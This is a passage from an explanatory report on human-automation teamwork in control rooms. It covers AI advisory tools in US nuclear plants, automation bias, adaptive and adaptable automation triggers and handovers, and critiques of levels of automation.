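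Nuclear regulators also consider whether a person or the software decides. In its 2023 AI strategic plan, the NRC distinguished four levels of AI use. At the second, software makes recommendations that could affect plant safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At the third, software decides and acts under human oversight, and at the fourth it does so without oversight. The NRC expects to scrutinise AI more closely as the level rises. In their 2024 joint guidance, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the American, British and Canadian regulators asked developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed.

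Researchers in the industry often go further than the regulators. Primer, a researcher whose team shares its results with the NRC, told Reuters Events in *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* that humans should stay in the loop and AI should not make the decision when the consequences could be serious. None of these bodies has shown experimentally that operators handle upsets better with AI advice than without it. Their position is a reasonable precaution for software whose failures nobody can yet predict well.

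### The assistants in American nuclear plants

AI spread quickly through American nuclear plants in 2026. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI for their operations, and that most had accepted.

The most widely offered assistant is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon built with three industry bodies and launched in August. Plants tried it for six months before the launch, including those of Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Its search models learned nuclear vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Another company, Nuclearn, has more than 65 American partners.

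| Tool | What it searches | What staff get from it |
|---|---|---|
| NIVA Knowledge Assistant | NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports | Answers to plain-language questions, with citations |
| NIVA Operating Experience Assistant | Records of past events at plants | Similar events, and a chat about them |
| Neutron, Atomic Canyon's platform for single stations | A station's procedures, maintenance history, licensing and engineering records | Answers from those records |
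| Nuclearn's products | Large collections of plant documents | Help with regulatory paperwork, and with finding out how staff solved an earlier problem |
| NIVA Troubleshooting Assistant, in development | Atomic Canyon's library of documents | Suggested failure points and step-by-step guidance, with citations |

All of this is work with documents. *IEEE Spectrum* stressed that the language models of both companies report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". They do not move valves, start pumps or tell a control room crew what to do during an upset. Southern Nuclear uses its own AI agents in a similar way. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* singles out three of these agents, which support maintenance teams.

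The troubleshooting assistant would come closest to the adviser supporters have in mind. In March, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) described the assistant's job as drawing up plans for degraded components or system conditions, and scheduled it for the second quarter. In August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. NEI Magazine expects engineers to check each suggestion against the original records before they touch any equipment. An operator may have only minutes to do this during an upset, compared with the hours an engineer may have when planning a repair.

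Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term, because of the regulation and risks involved, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rapid adoption of these tools shows that a cautious industry accepts AI that finds information for people, but it is not evidence about AI advice during an upset, since nobody uses the tools for that.

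### Advice takes time to read

Operators in an alarm flood already have too much to read, and an AI adviser gives them more. Bainbridge, whom supporters of advisory AI like to cite, made this objection herself. She described a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Suppose an operator needs four minutes to diagnose a fault unaided, and one minute to read a recommendation and check it against the instruments. If the recommendation passes the check, the operator saves three minutes. If it fails, the diagnosis takes five minutes instead of four. The advice only has to pass more than a quarter of the time to save time on average. But if the tank reaches the danger point after four and a half minutes, an operator who has to reject a recommendation will finish the diagnosis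 too late.

False alarms add to the operator's workload. Suppose an adviser assesses the plant every ten minutes, or about 52,500 times a year, and detects 19 of the year's 20 real upsets. If it wrongly reports an upset in 1 per cent of the other assessments, it produces about 525 false alerts, and only about one alert in 29 is real. If that error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, roughly one alert in four is real. For this reason CISA and its partners tell plant owners to compare a system's false positives with its true positives, and warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

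Supporters reply that operators can read good advice instead of working through the alarms. At Milford Haven, a single line reporting that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving would have taken seconds to read, and the operators could have confirmed it from two measurements. This reply is convincing for advice that is so easy to check, but less so for a system that learned its diagnosis from thousands of past readings and can't show the operator two that confirm it. The operator must also trust the advice enough to ignore the other alarms while acting on it.

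### Following wrong advice

Operators can also trust an aid too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events when it failed to point them out, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. Some also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and the other instruments, which were completely reliable. The participants were students, and trained operators may be more careful, but the experiment shows that people don't always use correct instruments that are in view.

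The case for advisory AI relies partly on the operator catching the software's errors, but an operator who approves every recommendation without checking won't catch them and only adds delay. Bainbridge argued that if a person merely carries out a computer's instructions, the computer could operate a more reliable device directly. She added that people following advice react more slowly and with less coordination than people who can work out the actions for themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. The advisory arrangement could therefore cause the loss of skill it is meant to prevent.

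Training is the usual remedy. CISA and its partners want staff to learn how to check an AI's output against other sources, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and what to do when the output is wrong. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are putting AI into the simulators that train nuclear operators. Instructors could let the AI adviser fail during a simulator session and see which operators notice. Another option is to ask operators for their own diagnosis before the screen shows the computer's. That would keep them thinking, but it would lose most of the time the advice was supposed to save.

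Designers can also make errors easier to see. Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI adviser might show the readings behind its diagnosis and flag any that conflict, so that the operator can check the diagnosis. Experiments are needed to show whether operators would do this under pressure, and researchers have begun to measure the effects of AI advice using a simulated formaldehyde plant.

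The replies are most convincing when the operator has several minutes and a clear way to test the advice. They are weakest when time is short, because an operator who cannot check a recommendation before the deadline must either trust it or ignore it. An operator who is too busy to read it does nothing, so the valve stays shut.

Bainbridge did not rule out letting the computer take over some decisions at such moments. She cited experiments in which people did better by hand when controlling a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggested to her that such help is best at high workloads. In another experiment, the computer took over decisions once a queue of tasks had built up. She warned that the person still has to know which tasks the computer is doing and how. An older study had also found that people under heavy load were more likely to override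 the computer.

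## The case for moving control during the event

The American engineer William Rouse first proposed adaptive automation in 1976. He had already described the idea to pilots, whose comments "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", according to a passage quoted in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). By 1987 pilots were positive about the idea, though still conservative.

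The case for moving control during the event starts with the fact that an upset can give operators more work than they can handle. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at 25 a minute for 11 minutes. Suppose each alarm takes one operator ten seconds to read and answer. Two operators can then handle 12 a minute, so the backlog grows by 13 a minute and reaches 143 after 11 minutes. If a computer took over half the alarms, the operators would still fall slightly behind. If it took over 60 per cent, ten a minute would remain, and the operators would have a little time to look for the cause.

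On an ordinary day the same two operators can answer every alarm themselves. A computer that permanently did 60 per cent of their work would leave them bored and out of practice, as Bainbridge feared. Supporters of adaptive automation therefore want the help to stop when the rush is over. They aim to keep the workload neither too high nor too low, and they expect that operators who do the work themselves most of the time will stay practised.

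A fixed division of work also has to suit an average operator, so it takes tasks away from good operators who could have managed them. The same person can also do less when tired or short of time. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, concludes that designers have to decide "who does what and when", whereas traditional function allocation decides only who does what.

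### Choosing a trigger

The simplest trigger is an event in the plant. A reactor shutdown or the start of an alarm flood could make the computer take over control of the tank pressures until the plant is stable. The designer needs no sensors on the operator and can test the rule in advance. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, which works this way. Before combat, the ship's commander chooses a set of rules, which is kept small so that the people choosing it can foresee its effects. Under one setting, a critical event makes the system prepare a missile, and a person presses the fire button. Under another, the system fires by itself because nobody could react in time.

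However, an event trigger passes work to the computer when the event occurs, whether or not the operator is overloaded. The computer will take work away from an experienced operator who was coping, and it will give no help to a new operator who is struggling on an uneventful day.

Control can also pass to the computer when the operator's performance falls. The computer might take over the tank when the operator answers alarms more slowly than usual or lets a level drift out of range. This needs no special equipment and adjusts to each person, but the help may come late because performance has to fall first. People under pressure often protect their main task by trying harder and let smaller tasks slip, so the main task can look fine until they are close to their limit. Operators also do a lot of their work without touching anything, such as studying a trend display for three minutes, and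 the computer has nothing to measure during that time.

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested different versions of the performance trigger on data from three experiments with a simulated process plant, in which 10, 38 and 40 people took part. They varied the task that the computer measured, the baseline for normal performance and the size of the drop that set off the trigger. No version was convincingly effective. The triggers were generally better at detecting real declines than at avoiding false alarms. To the researchers' surprise, the main task was usually a better guide than the side task, which experimenters often add because they expect it to reveal overload first. The researchers suspect that a good performance trigger may be hard to design for any very complex workplace, which would include a control room during an upset.

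Signals from the body, such as heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity, are available continuously, even when the operator is only watching. Their accuracy is disputed, the equipment costs money, and some people dislike wearing it. A signal may also show that the operator is under strain without showing which task is causing it, and then the computer has no basis for choosing what to take over.

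Which task the computer takes over matters because some tasks are easier to combine than others. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resource, such as vision or hearing. An operator reading alarms on four screens would get more relief if the computer took over another reading task than if it took over the phone calls.

A trigger can also rely on a model of the operator, which predicts overload from the operator's tasks. In 1978, Walden and Rouse modelled a pilot as a single clerk serving a queue of customers, with each customer representing an event that needs attention. In their flight simulation, people took longer to handle events when they also had to steer, but the difficulty of the steering made no difference. If operators are similar, taking a whole task away may help them much more than making it easier. A model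 needs no sensors and can predict an overload before it happens. However, its predictions are only as good as the theory behind it, and recalibrating it takes an expert. Abnormal events are also the ones its builders were least able to foresee.

Designers can combine triggers, much as safety engineers apply voting logic to several sensors. Suppose two independent triggers each detect 80 per cent of overloads and each fire wrongly in 5 per cent of quiet periods. If the computer takes over only when both fire, wrong take-overs fall to 0.25 per cent of quiet periods, but the computer detects only 64 per cent of overloads. The tank rule described earlier works this way, because it requires both a predicted danger and an operator who has not touched the valve.

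Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, compared triggers across 35 experiments. Triggers based on the operator's state brought the largest gains, followed by event triggers. Performance triggers brought the smallest and least consistent gains. The experiments used different tasks in different industries, so the trigger may not be the only reason for the ranking, but the ranking is consistent with the trouble that Sauer and colleagues had.

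### One control loop, step by step

Suppose an operator is dealing with a fault in the reactor when the pressure in the methanol tank starts to fall as well. An adaptive system could work like this:

1. Measure. Every ten seconds, the computer adds up how long the waiting tasks will take. It finds nine minutes of work, four of them for the tank, and the operator has six minutes to finish it all. The load is 9/6, or 1.5.
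2. Compare. The threshold for a take-over is 1. The load has to stay above it for 30 seconds, so that a brief burst of alarms does not cause a shift.
3. Shift. The computer takes over the tank, sounds a tone and marks the tank on the screen as automatic. The operator now has four and a half minutes of work and five and a half minutes to do it in, a load of about 0.8.
4. Hold. The computer keeps the tank for at least five minutes, even if the load drops sooner.
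5. Return. After that, the computer works out what the load would be if the operator had the tank again. When this figure has stayed below 0.7 for a minute, the computer shows the operator the tank's pressure and the changes it has made, and then hands the tank back.

The last two steps prevent the system from switching back and forth. With a single threshold and no minimum time, the computer would return the tank to the operator as soon as the load fell to 0.8. The load would then jump to about 1.5, and the computer would take over again. Thermostats have a gap between their two switching temperatures for the same reason.

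Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, tested loops like this on students for NASA. The students kept the water in two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units while watching four gauges and clicking on a bar whenever it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. In one version, it did so when a reservoir left its range, when the student missed more than 10 per cent of the critical gauge readings, or when the student made four slow clicks in a row. A click counted as slow if the student's response time was more than one standard deviation above their average.

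Requiring four slow clicks in a row makes the computer much less likely to react to chance variation. If response times followed a bell curve, about one click in six would be slow by chance. If each click were also independent of the one before, all four would be slow by chance in only about one in 1,600 runs of four. The drawback is that the computer reacts three clicks later than it would if it acted on the first slow click.

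In a second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery compared an immediate take-over with one that waited until performance had kept declining for two screen updates. Students scored an average of 1,577 points with the delay and 1,377 without it, though with the delay they dealt with slightly fewer of the critical gauge readings (91.5 per cent instead of 93.1). A small delay was clearly worthwhile in that task, but a tank two minutes from danger leaves less time for one.

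### Giving a task back to the operator

The best-known evidence for handing control back to the operator concerns attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system handled the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. For the first 40 minutes, every group missed most of the failures.

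In the middle of the second session, one group got the engine task back for ten minutes and then returned it to the automatic system. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few failures got it back. The control groups never got it back. Over the remaining 40 minutes, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

The result supports the claim that people monitor a machine better if they have recently done its task themselves. Both methods worked, and one of them needed only a clock. A plant could therefore get this benefit without measuring anyone's workload, by scheduling short periods of manual control, as Bainbridge had already recommended.

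Monitoring a process well is still different from being able to run it, and there is very little evidence on how adaptive automation affects the ability to run it. None of the 35 experiments in Johnson's analysis measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive automation, because the computer had handled the critical parts.

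That second finding points to a weakness in Rouse's argument. If the computer takes over the tank whenever there is an upset, the operator practises the task only on quiet days, when it is easier. In a process plant there may be little practice even then, because ordinary controllers already hold the pressures and levels. When the AI system returns control of the tank, the operator mostly goes back to watching a controller, whereas a pilot or driver would have something to steer. Plant managers who want practised operators would have to arrange the practice separately.

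### How much to take over, and for how long

A designer also has to choose how much the computer does after it takes over and how long it keeps control. Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. People ran a changing control task while watching a gauge. The computer took part in the control task for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level of automation, and people worked by hand for the rest. Other trials were entirely manual or entirely automatic. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes a version with thirty participants.

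The level of automation mainly determined how well people performed the control task and how much they knew about it. Performance was best at a low level that the thesis calls "batch processing", in which the person decides what to do and the computer carries it out. Intermediate levels gave people better situation awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload.

Workload and how well people watched the gauge depended mainly on the length of the take-over. When the computer controlled the task for longer, people had more attention to spare and caught more on the gauge. Very short take-overs may therefore do little to free an operator to deal with a reactor fault.

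Kaber and Endsley found that the best level of automation and the best length of time did not perform best in combination, so a designer cannot choose each separately and expect both benefits. At the level that performed best, the computer carried out the actions, and in Endsley and Kaber's earlier experiment, people recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been doing this. The level that works best while the computer is right may therefore leave the operator worse off when it fails.

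This experiment passed control back and forth on a fixed schedule, so it tested the effects of these transfers but not whether a trigger can start them at the right moment. The same is true of the group whose engine task came back at a fixed time.

### Letting the operator start the shift

Some researchers accept that control should move during the event but want the operator to move it. In the best-known design, the playbook of Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, the operator delegates a task to the computer by calling a play, much as a sports captain starts a complicated, practised manoeuvre with one word. The operator could call "hold the tank" and leave the computer to choose the nitrogen flow and the pump speed. If there is more time, the operator can add conditions, for example that the pump must not slow by more than 20 per cent, or specify every step.

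In 2007 Miller and Parasuraman described the choice between adaptive and adaptable automation as a trade-off between workload and predictability. As automation becomes able to do more, people must either spend more effort directing it or accept that its behaviour is less predictable. Adaptive automation gives the operator less to do, but the operator may not know what the machine will do next. Operators of adaptable automation know what it will do because they gave the order, but giving it takes time and thought.

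In her 2022 review *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Gloria Calhoun, a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, prefers to let the operator, rather than the system, decide when control moves. One advantage is that operators can take account of things no trigger measures. An operator may know that a maintenance crew is working beside the tank, or may be slow to answer alarms because the shift supervisor is asking questions. A performance trigger would treat that delay as overload.

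Adaptable automation is also easier to build because it does not require measuring the operator. Aegis commanders delegate before a fight begins, and an operator could likewise use the calm before an upset, telling the computer at the start of a work shift which tanks it may take over and under what conditions. The automation would still be adaptive during the upset, since the computer would initiate the transfer of control, but the operator would have chosen the rule and would be less likely to be surprised by it.

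### Comparing the two

Sauer's group at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland compared the two approaches using AutoCAMS, a simulation of the air supply in a spacecraft cabin. The simulation is a reasonable substitute for a small process plant because people have to keep pressure and several other values within limits and find faults in a largely automatic system. The researchers trained 36 people for three hours and tested them for four, partly in loud noise to create stress. One version of the automation was adaptable and two were adaptive, one triggered by plant events and the other by falling performance.

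No version clearly produced better performance than the others, though with only about a dozen people for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. People with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. People with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that people worry about "being taken over" when they falter, which would mean that a trigger meant to relieve stress was adding to it.

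In another experiment with AutoCAMS, the group let 60 people control the level of automation. Some could change it whenever they liked, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three methods reduced the harmful effects of noise. Stress therefore did not stop these people from delegating sensibly, although laboratory noise is less stressful than a plant upset.

The wider literature does not settle whether the operator or the machine should start a shift in control. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 experimental papers, most of them about cars or aircraft. Performance tended to be better in normal conditions with adaptive automation, where the machine starts the shift, while awareness and trust tended to be higher with adaptable automation, where the person does. Johnson's analysis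 found moderate average gains over fixed automation or manual work, about 0.35 standard deviations for performance and 0.5 for workload. A gain of 0.35 means that the average person with the changing automation did better than roughly 64 per cent of people without it. But Johnson combined shifts started by people with shifts started by the machine, so these averages cannot show which is better.

The main argument against adaptable automation is that an overloaded operator may not use it. Saghafian and colleagues report that operators may not realize they need help until it is too late, or may be too busy to work out how much automation to ask for. Operators also tend to be cautious and change the level of automation as little as possible.

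Montgomery's first experiment, with 17 students, gives an idea of how this happens. The table shows average results for the gauge task.

| Who starts and ends the automation | Screen updates with the computer watching the gauges | Critical gauge readings reset | Mistaken key presses per 100 automated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student starts and ends it | 19 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Computer starts it, student ends it | 53 | 93% | 6.1 |
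| Computer starts and ends it | 30 | 87% | 9.4 |

When students had to ask for help, they asked for little, and they did not ask for more when the reservoirs became harder to control. When the computer started the shift in control, its share of the work rose with difficulty. But students earned points for gauges they reset themselves and none for gauges the computer reset, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that people delegate too little. When Montgomery adjusted the scores for this, students no longer did best when they started every shift themselves. Operators may have similar reasons to hold on to a task, for instance if managers judge them by how rarely they need help.

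When students in the experiment relied more on the computer, they reacted faster to the red bar and fewer critical gauge readings went unanswered, but they did not control the reservoirs any better. Taking a side task away from an operator may not improve the response to the main fault, particularly if the operator is struggling to diagnose it.

### What switching costs

The last column of the table counts presses on gauge keys when the computer was already controlling the gauges. Human-factors researchers call these mode errors, because the person acts as if the machine were in a different mode. They were rarest when the student started the change of control and most common when the computer both took the gauges and returned them, even though a tone and an on-screen message alerted the students each time. In a plant, an operator might similarly adjust the nitrogen valve without realising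 that the computer is already adjusting it. If both raised the flow, the pressure would overshoot.

Montgomery suspected that students lost track because the computer merely informed them of each change. So in one condition of the second experiment, the computer signalled when it was time to switch, and the students pressed the key themselves. If they ignored the signal, the display changed colour in steps from white to red. The students made fewer mode errors this way than when the computer took over the gauges itself. Their scores were also among the highest when the signal came only after a sustained decline.

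Prompting seems a good compromise when the operator has a few seconds to respond. Operators don't have to notice their own overload, and they still know who is in control. But the prompt adds one more signal to an alarm flood, and an operator who has stopped responding to alarms may not respond to the prompt either.

Every shift also takes time. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) calls regular cycling between person and machine a problematic long-term strategy because of the overhead of taking over, giving up and resuming manual control. Suppose the tank needs four minutes of the operator's attention, and the operator needs 20 seconds to notice and understand a take-over and 90 seconds to pick the task up again. One take-over and hand-back then saves the operator 130 seconds. Two save only 20 seconds, and with three the operator loses 90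 seconds.

Timing can justify a shift of control even when it saves the operator no time overall. In this example, most of the added time comes at the hand-back, when the rush is over and the operator has 90 seconds to spare. The 20 seconds at the start matter more because the operator has the least time then. Designers should therefore keep the take-over message very short and save the details for the hand-back. They should also avoid frequent changes, which can reduce operators' trust. Johnson describes an experiment in which the automation changed modes so often that people wondered whether it had a fault.

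### Which way control should move

All the adaptive systems described so far give work to the machine when the person is overloaded. Some car makers do the opposite, making drivers take back the steering when they stop paying attention. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. Thirty-one people drove at a constant 70 kilometres an hour and had to change a CD six times. An eye tracker monitored whether they were looking at the road.

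In the "backup" condition, people steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. The computer then steered until they had watched the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the "forced" condition, the computer steered until people had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then they had to steer. The table shows medians, except in the first and last rows.

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
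| Share of the drive that the computer steered | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from the lane's centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from the lane's centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 47 | 32 | 47 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

Backup was better than manual driving on every steering measure. Forced return had the best average, because the computer steered most of the time, but its largest errors were nearly twice those of backup. A plant manager would care more about the largest error, since exceeding a safety limit once shuts down the plant, however steady the pressure was before.

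This finding is compatible with the flight experiment, in which people became more watchful after getting a task back, because the handovers differed. Those people got the task back for ten minutes as part of the session, while the drivers got the steering back with their hands full of CDs. In a control room, the system should return tasks when the operator has time for them. An AI system that stopped controlling the tank and handed it to the operator in the middle of an alarm flood would repeat the forced condition.

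Other parts of the result apply less well to a process plant. The simulated steering never failed, and the correct action in lane keeping is obvious. In a plant upset, the computer may have misdiagnosed the fault, and if it takes over, it will act on that wrong diagnosis. People in the backup condition also looked away from the road more than the others, because they could rely on the computer. An operator who relied on the tank system in the same way would not be watching if it opened the wrong valve.

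A control room would also need a different trigger. A driver who looks away from the road is neglecting the main task, but an operator may have good reason to look away from the tank display and study the reactor. Even in the simulator, people who glanced quickly back and forth never looked away long enough to set off the take-over.

While the computer steered, the steering wheel on the desk did not move with the simulated car, so the car's steering could jump to a different angle when the person took back control. Cabrall and colleagues think this may explain some of the large errors in the forced condition. Plant controllers normally avoid such a jump by matching the manual setting to the automatic one before they switch. The operator also needs to know what the automation has done before taking over, and no controller provides this information automatically. If the AI system has slowed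 the pump to keep the tank's pressure up, the operator who gets the tank back will see a normal pressure and may speed the pump up again without knowing why it was slow.

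## The case against dividing tasks by level of automation

Even with a better trigger, an operator who regains control of the methanol tank could undo what the computer did, because the operator would know who was in control but not what the computer had been doing or why. Some human-factors researchers think designers invite such mistakes when they start by asking which tasks the machine should do and at what level of automation. They want designers to ask how the operator and the machine will work together on the same problem.

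### Automation changes the operator's job

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, a paper that later critics still cite, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued against dividing tasks by level of automation. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Lists of this kind go back to a 1951 report by Paul Fitts and colleagues. They usually give people the work that needs creativity, adaptability or problem-solving, and machines the work that needs precision, repetition or speed.

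A designer who works from such a list assumes that a task can move from person to machine and leave everything else as it was. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. If a computer takes over the nitrogen flow, the operator has one task fewer but now has to know the computer's target pressure, whether its sensor is working properly and under what conditions it will stop. Nobody had to know these things when the operator set the flow by hand. The operators at Nanjing had taken on this kind of work with the coordinating software, and they did not recognise that the software was following a false reading.

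For Dekker and Woods, the more pressing question is therefore "How do we make them get along together?" Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, answer that designers must build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, given the state of the process. Directability means users can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to.

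For the tank, an observable system might show that it is holding the pressure by running the pump at 70 per cent, and that it will open the nitrogen valve further if the pressure keeps falling. If the system were also directable, the operator could tell it to leave the pump alone and use only nitrogen. At level 6 on the ten-level scale, the operator can only cancel the action or let it happen. Miller and Parasuraman's playbook comes closer to what these critics want because an operator can attach conditions to a play.

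Later researchers asked for more, and a 2004 list has ten requirements for a machine to be a team player. For example, it must be predictable to its teammates, interpret signals of their intentions, negotiate with them and help to manage everyone's attention. The engineer Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto presented the list in a talk collected in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011). He also quoted Cook, Nemeth and Dekker's verdict that making machines team players had proved "considerably harder to do than to imagine".

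### An attempt to measure the level

Supporters of levels need to be able to say how automated a piece of work is. In 1998, researchers at Halden in Norway, where an international project studies operators in simulated nuclear control rooms, ran an experiment that depended on this. They wanted to compare realistic scenarios with high and low levels of automation, so two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios and classified them.

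The researchers believed that the level of automation and the task are linked in real work, so they let both vary from one scenario to the next. If operators did worse in one scenario, the cause could have been the automation or the scenario itself. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that they later reanalysed the data, got ambiguous results, and tried to check the experts' classification by calculation.

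The simulated plant had five kinds of automatic device. The examples in the table show what each might do at the methanol tank.

| Device | What it does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Prevents an action in a safety-critical situation | The pump will not start while the tank pressure is too low |
| Controller | Regulates a value | Nitrogen flows in to hold the pressure steady |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its operating range | The pump slows when the pressure drops |
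| Protection | Keeps a value from passing a safety limit | The pump stops just before air could enter the tank |
| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a set order | The heater and the pump start in sequence |

For each scenario, Jamieson and Skraaning had the number of devices involved and the total time they were active, along with the same figures for "manual replacements", in which operators did the work by hand. They tried many ways of combining these numbers into an index. One index subtracted the number of manual replacements from the number of actions by controllers, protections and programs, and another did the same with durations. Some combined counts and durations, some ignored the manual work, and some treated each kind of device separately.

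A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. In scenario A, automatic devices act 30 times for a total of 20 minutes, and operators step in 25 times for a total of 10 minutes. In scenario B, the devices act 12 times for 40 minutes, and operators step in twice for 35 minutes.

| Index | Scenario A | Scenario B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic actions minus manual ones | 5 | 10 | B |
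| Automatic minutes minus manual ones | 10 | 5 | A |
| Automatic actions only | 30 | 12 | A |
| Automatic minutes only | 20 | 40 | B |

Jamieson and Skraaning had this problem with the real scenarios. Their calculations gave conflicting results, which they could not match to the experts' judgement, and they found that almost any classification was possible. They ask whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality.

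That goes further than six scenarios can support. The indexes added up very different things, so a controller slightly adjusting a valve might count as much as a protection system stopping the plant. A better index might have agreed with the experts. Sheridan and Verplank's scale also describes one task at a time, and a single task, such as setting the nitrogen flow, is easy to place on it. But the exercise is a good reason to distrust any level assigned to a whole plant or a whole upset. When an operator is overloaded, an adaptive system has to take over particular tasks rather than simply "raise the level", and the effect on the operator will depend on which tasks it takes over.

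People outside the nuclear industry have had similar trouble. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written strict levels of automation into their policies. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the resulting combinations cannot be ranked in a single order. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group had already discussed levels over five or six meetings by the time its members met at a workshop in 2014. When a speaker there asked whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

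### French procedures and Nordic turbines

Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, find the same weakness in nuclear plants that are already running. France's four N4 reactors started up in the late 1990s with digital control rooms. During an emergency, the computer selects the procedure that fits the state of the plant and displays live data with it. French researchers judged the system a success overall, but crews had difficulty understanding its logic and working with it.

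Operators sometimes judged that the strategy in the procedures did not suit the situation. During an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, the crew decided that actions not called for by the procedure would work better. They lost time because they had to work outside the system to take those actions. Yet the French researchers also saw signs that operators relied on the system too much, accepting its recommendations when they were in doubt.

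A description of who does what would miss both problems. It would record that the computer selects the procedure and the crew follows it, but not what happens when the crew disagrees. Fernandes and colleagues regard a procedure as a tool that operators use along with their own knowledge, and they doubt that automating a plant's procedures is enough to automate its operation. They cite a Halden study of Swedish crews in complex emergencies, in which 67 per cent of the crews' deliberate departures from the procedure had positive consequences. That supports giving crews room to depart from procedures, but a third of the departures did not help, so crews would also benefit from a system that kept supporting and warning them after they departed.

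An automated procedure starts up and shuts down the turbines at Nordic nuclear plants. A typical version has about six sequences, 15 to 20 main steps and 50 to 70 smaller ones, each with conditions that the plant must meet before and after. Researchers interviewed and tested 19 participants from five control rooms in two countries. The operators were apprehensive about the system and described several times when its switch from manual to automatic operation surprised them. They had trouble coordinating it with their other work, and when a sequence stopped partway, they struggled to understand what they needed to do.

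Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, describes such a system, drawing on interviews with seven Swedish turbine operators during simulator training. One complaint was that the system "doesn't show what it is doing". The panel stays dark when all conditions are met. If a condition fails for a moment and recovers, a light blinks, but the control room's event list does not record it, so the operator cannot find out what the blink meant. Another operator accidentally shut down the turbine during a test. One condition for the sequence had not been met, and the panel would have shown this only if the operator had pressed an extra button first.

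These are failures of observability, as the critics would expect. However, the same operators cared about the level of automation too. They could work by hand, let the system run one sequence at a time and check the result before starting the next, or let it run through all the sequences. Most of what they liked was in the middle option, which had the machine's speed and accuracy and left them time to think. They said the sequences could "run away from you" in fully automatic mode. Andersson treats problems of level and usability as separate, which seems right. With better displays, operators would have understood the blink, but they might still have needed the pause between sequences.

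### Showing what the automation is doing

Some faults appear only when devices work side by side. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists several, including automatic systems that work against each other and, as Bainbridge had warned, automatic systems that hide a failed component. If the methanol tank leaks, a controller that adds nitrogen to keep the pressure normal hides the leak while doing its task correctly at its assigned level. An operator who could see how much nitrogen it was adding might suspect a leak.

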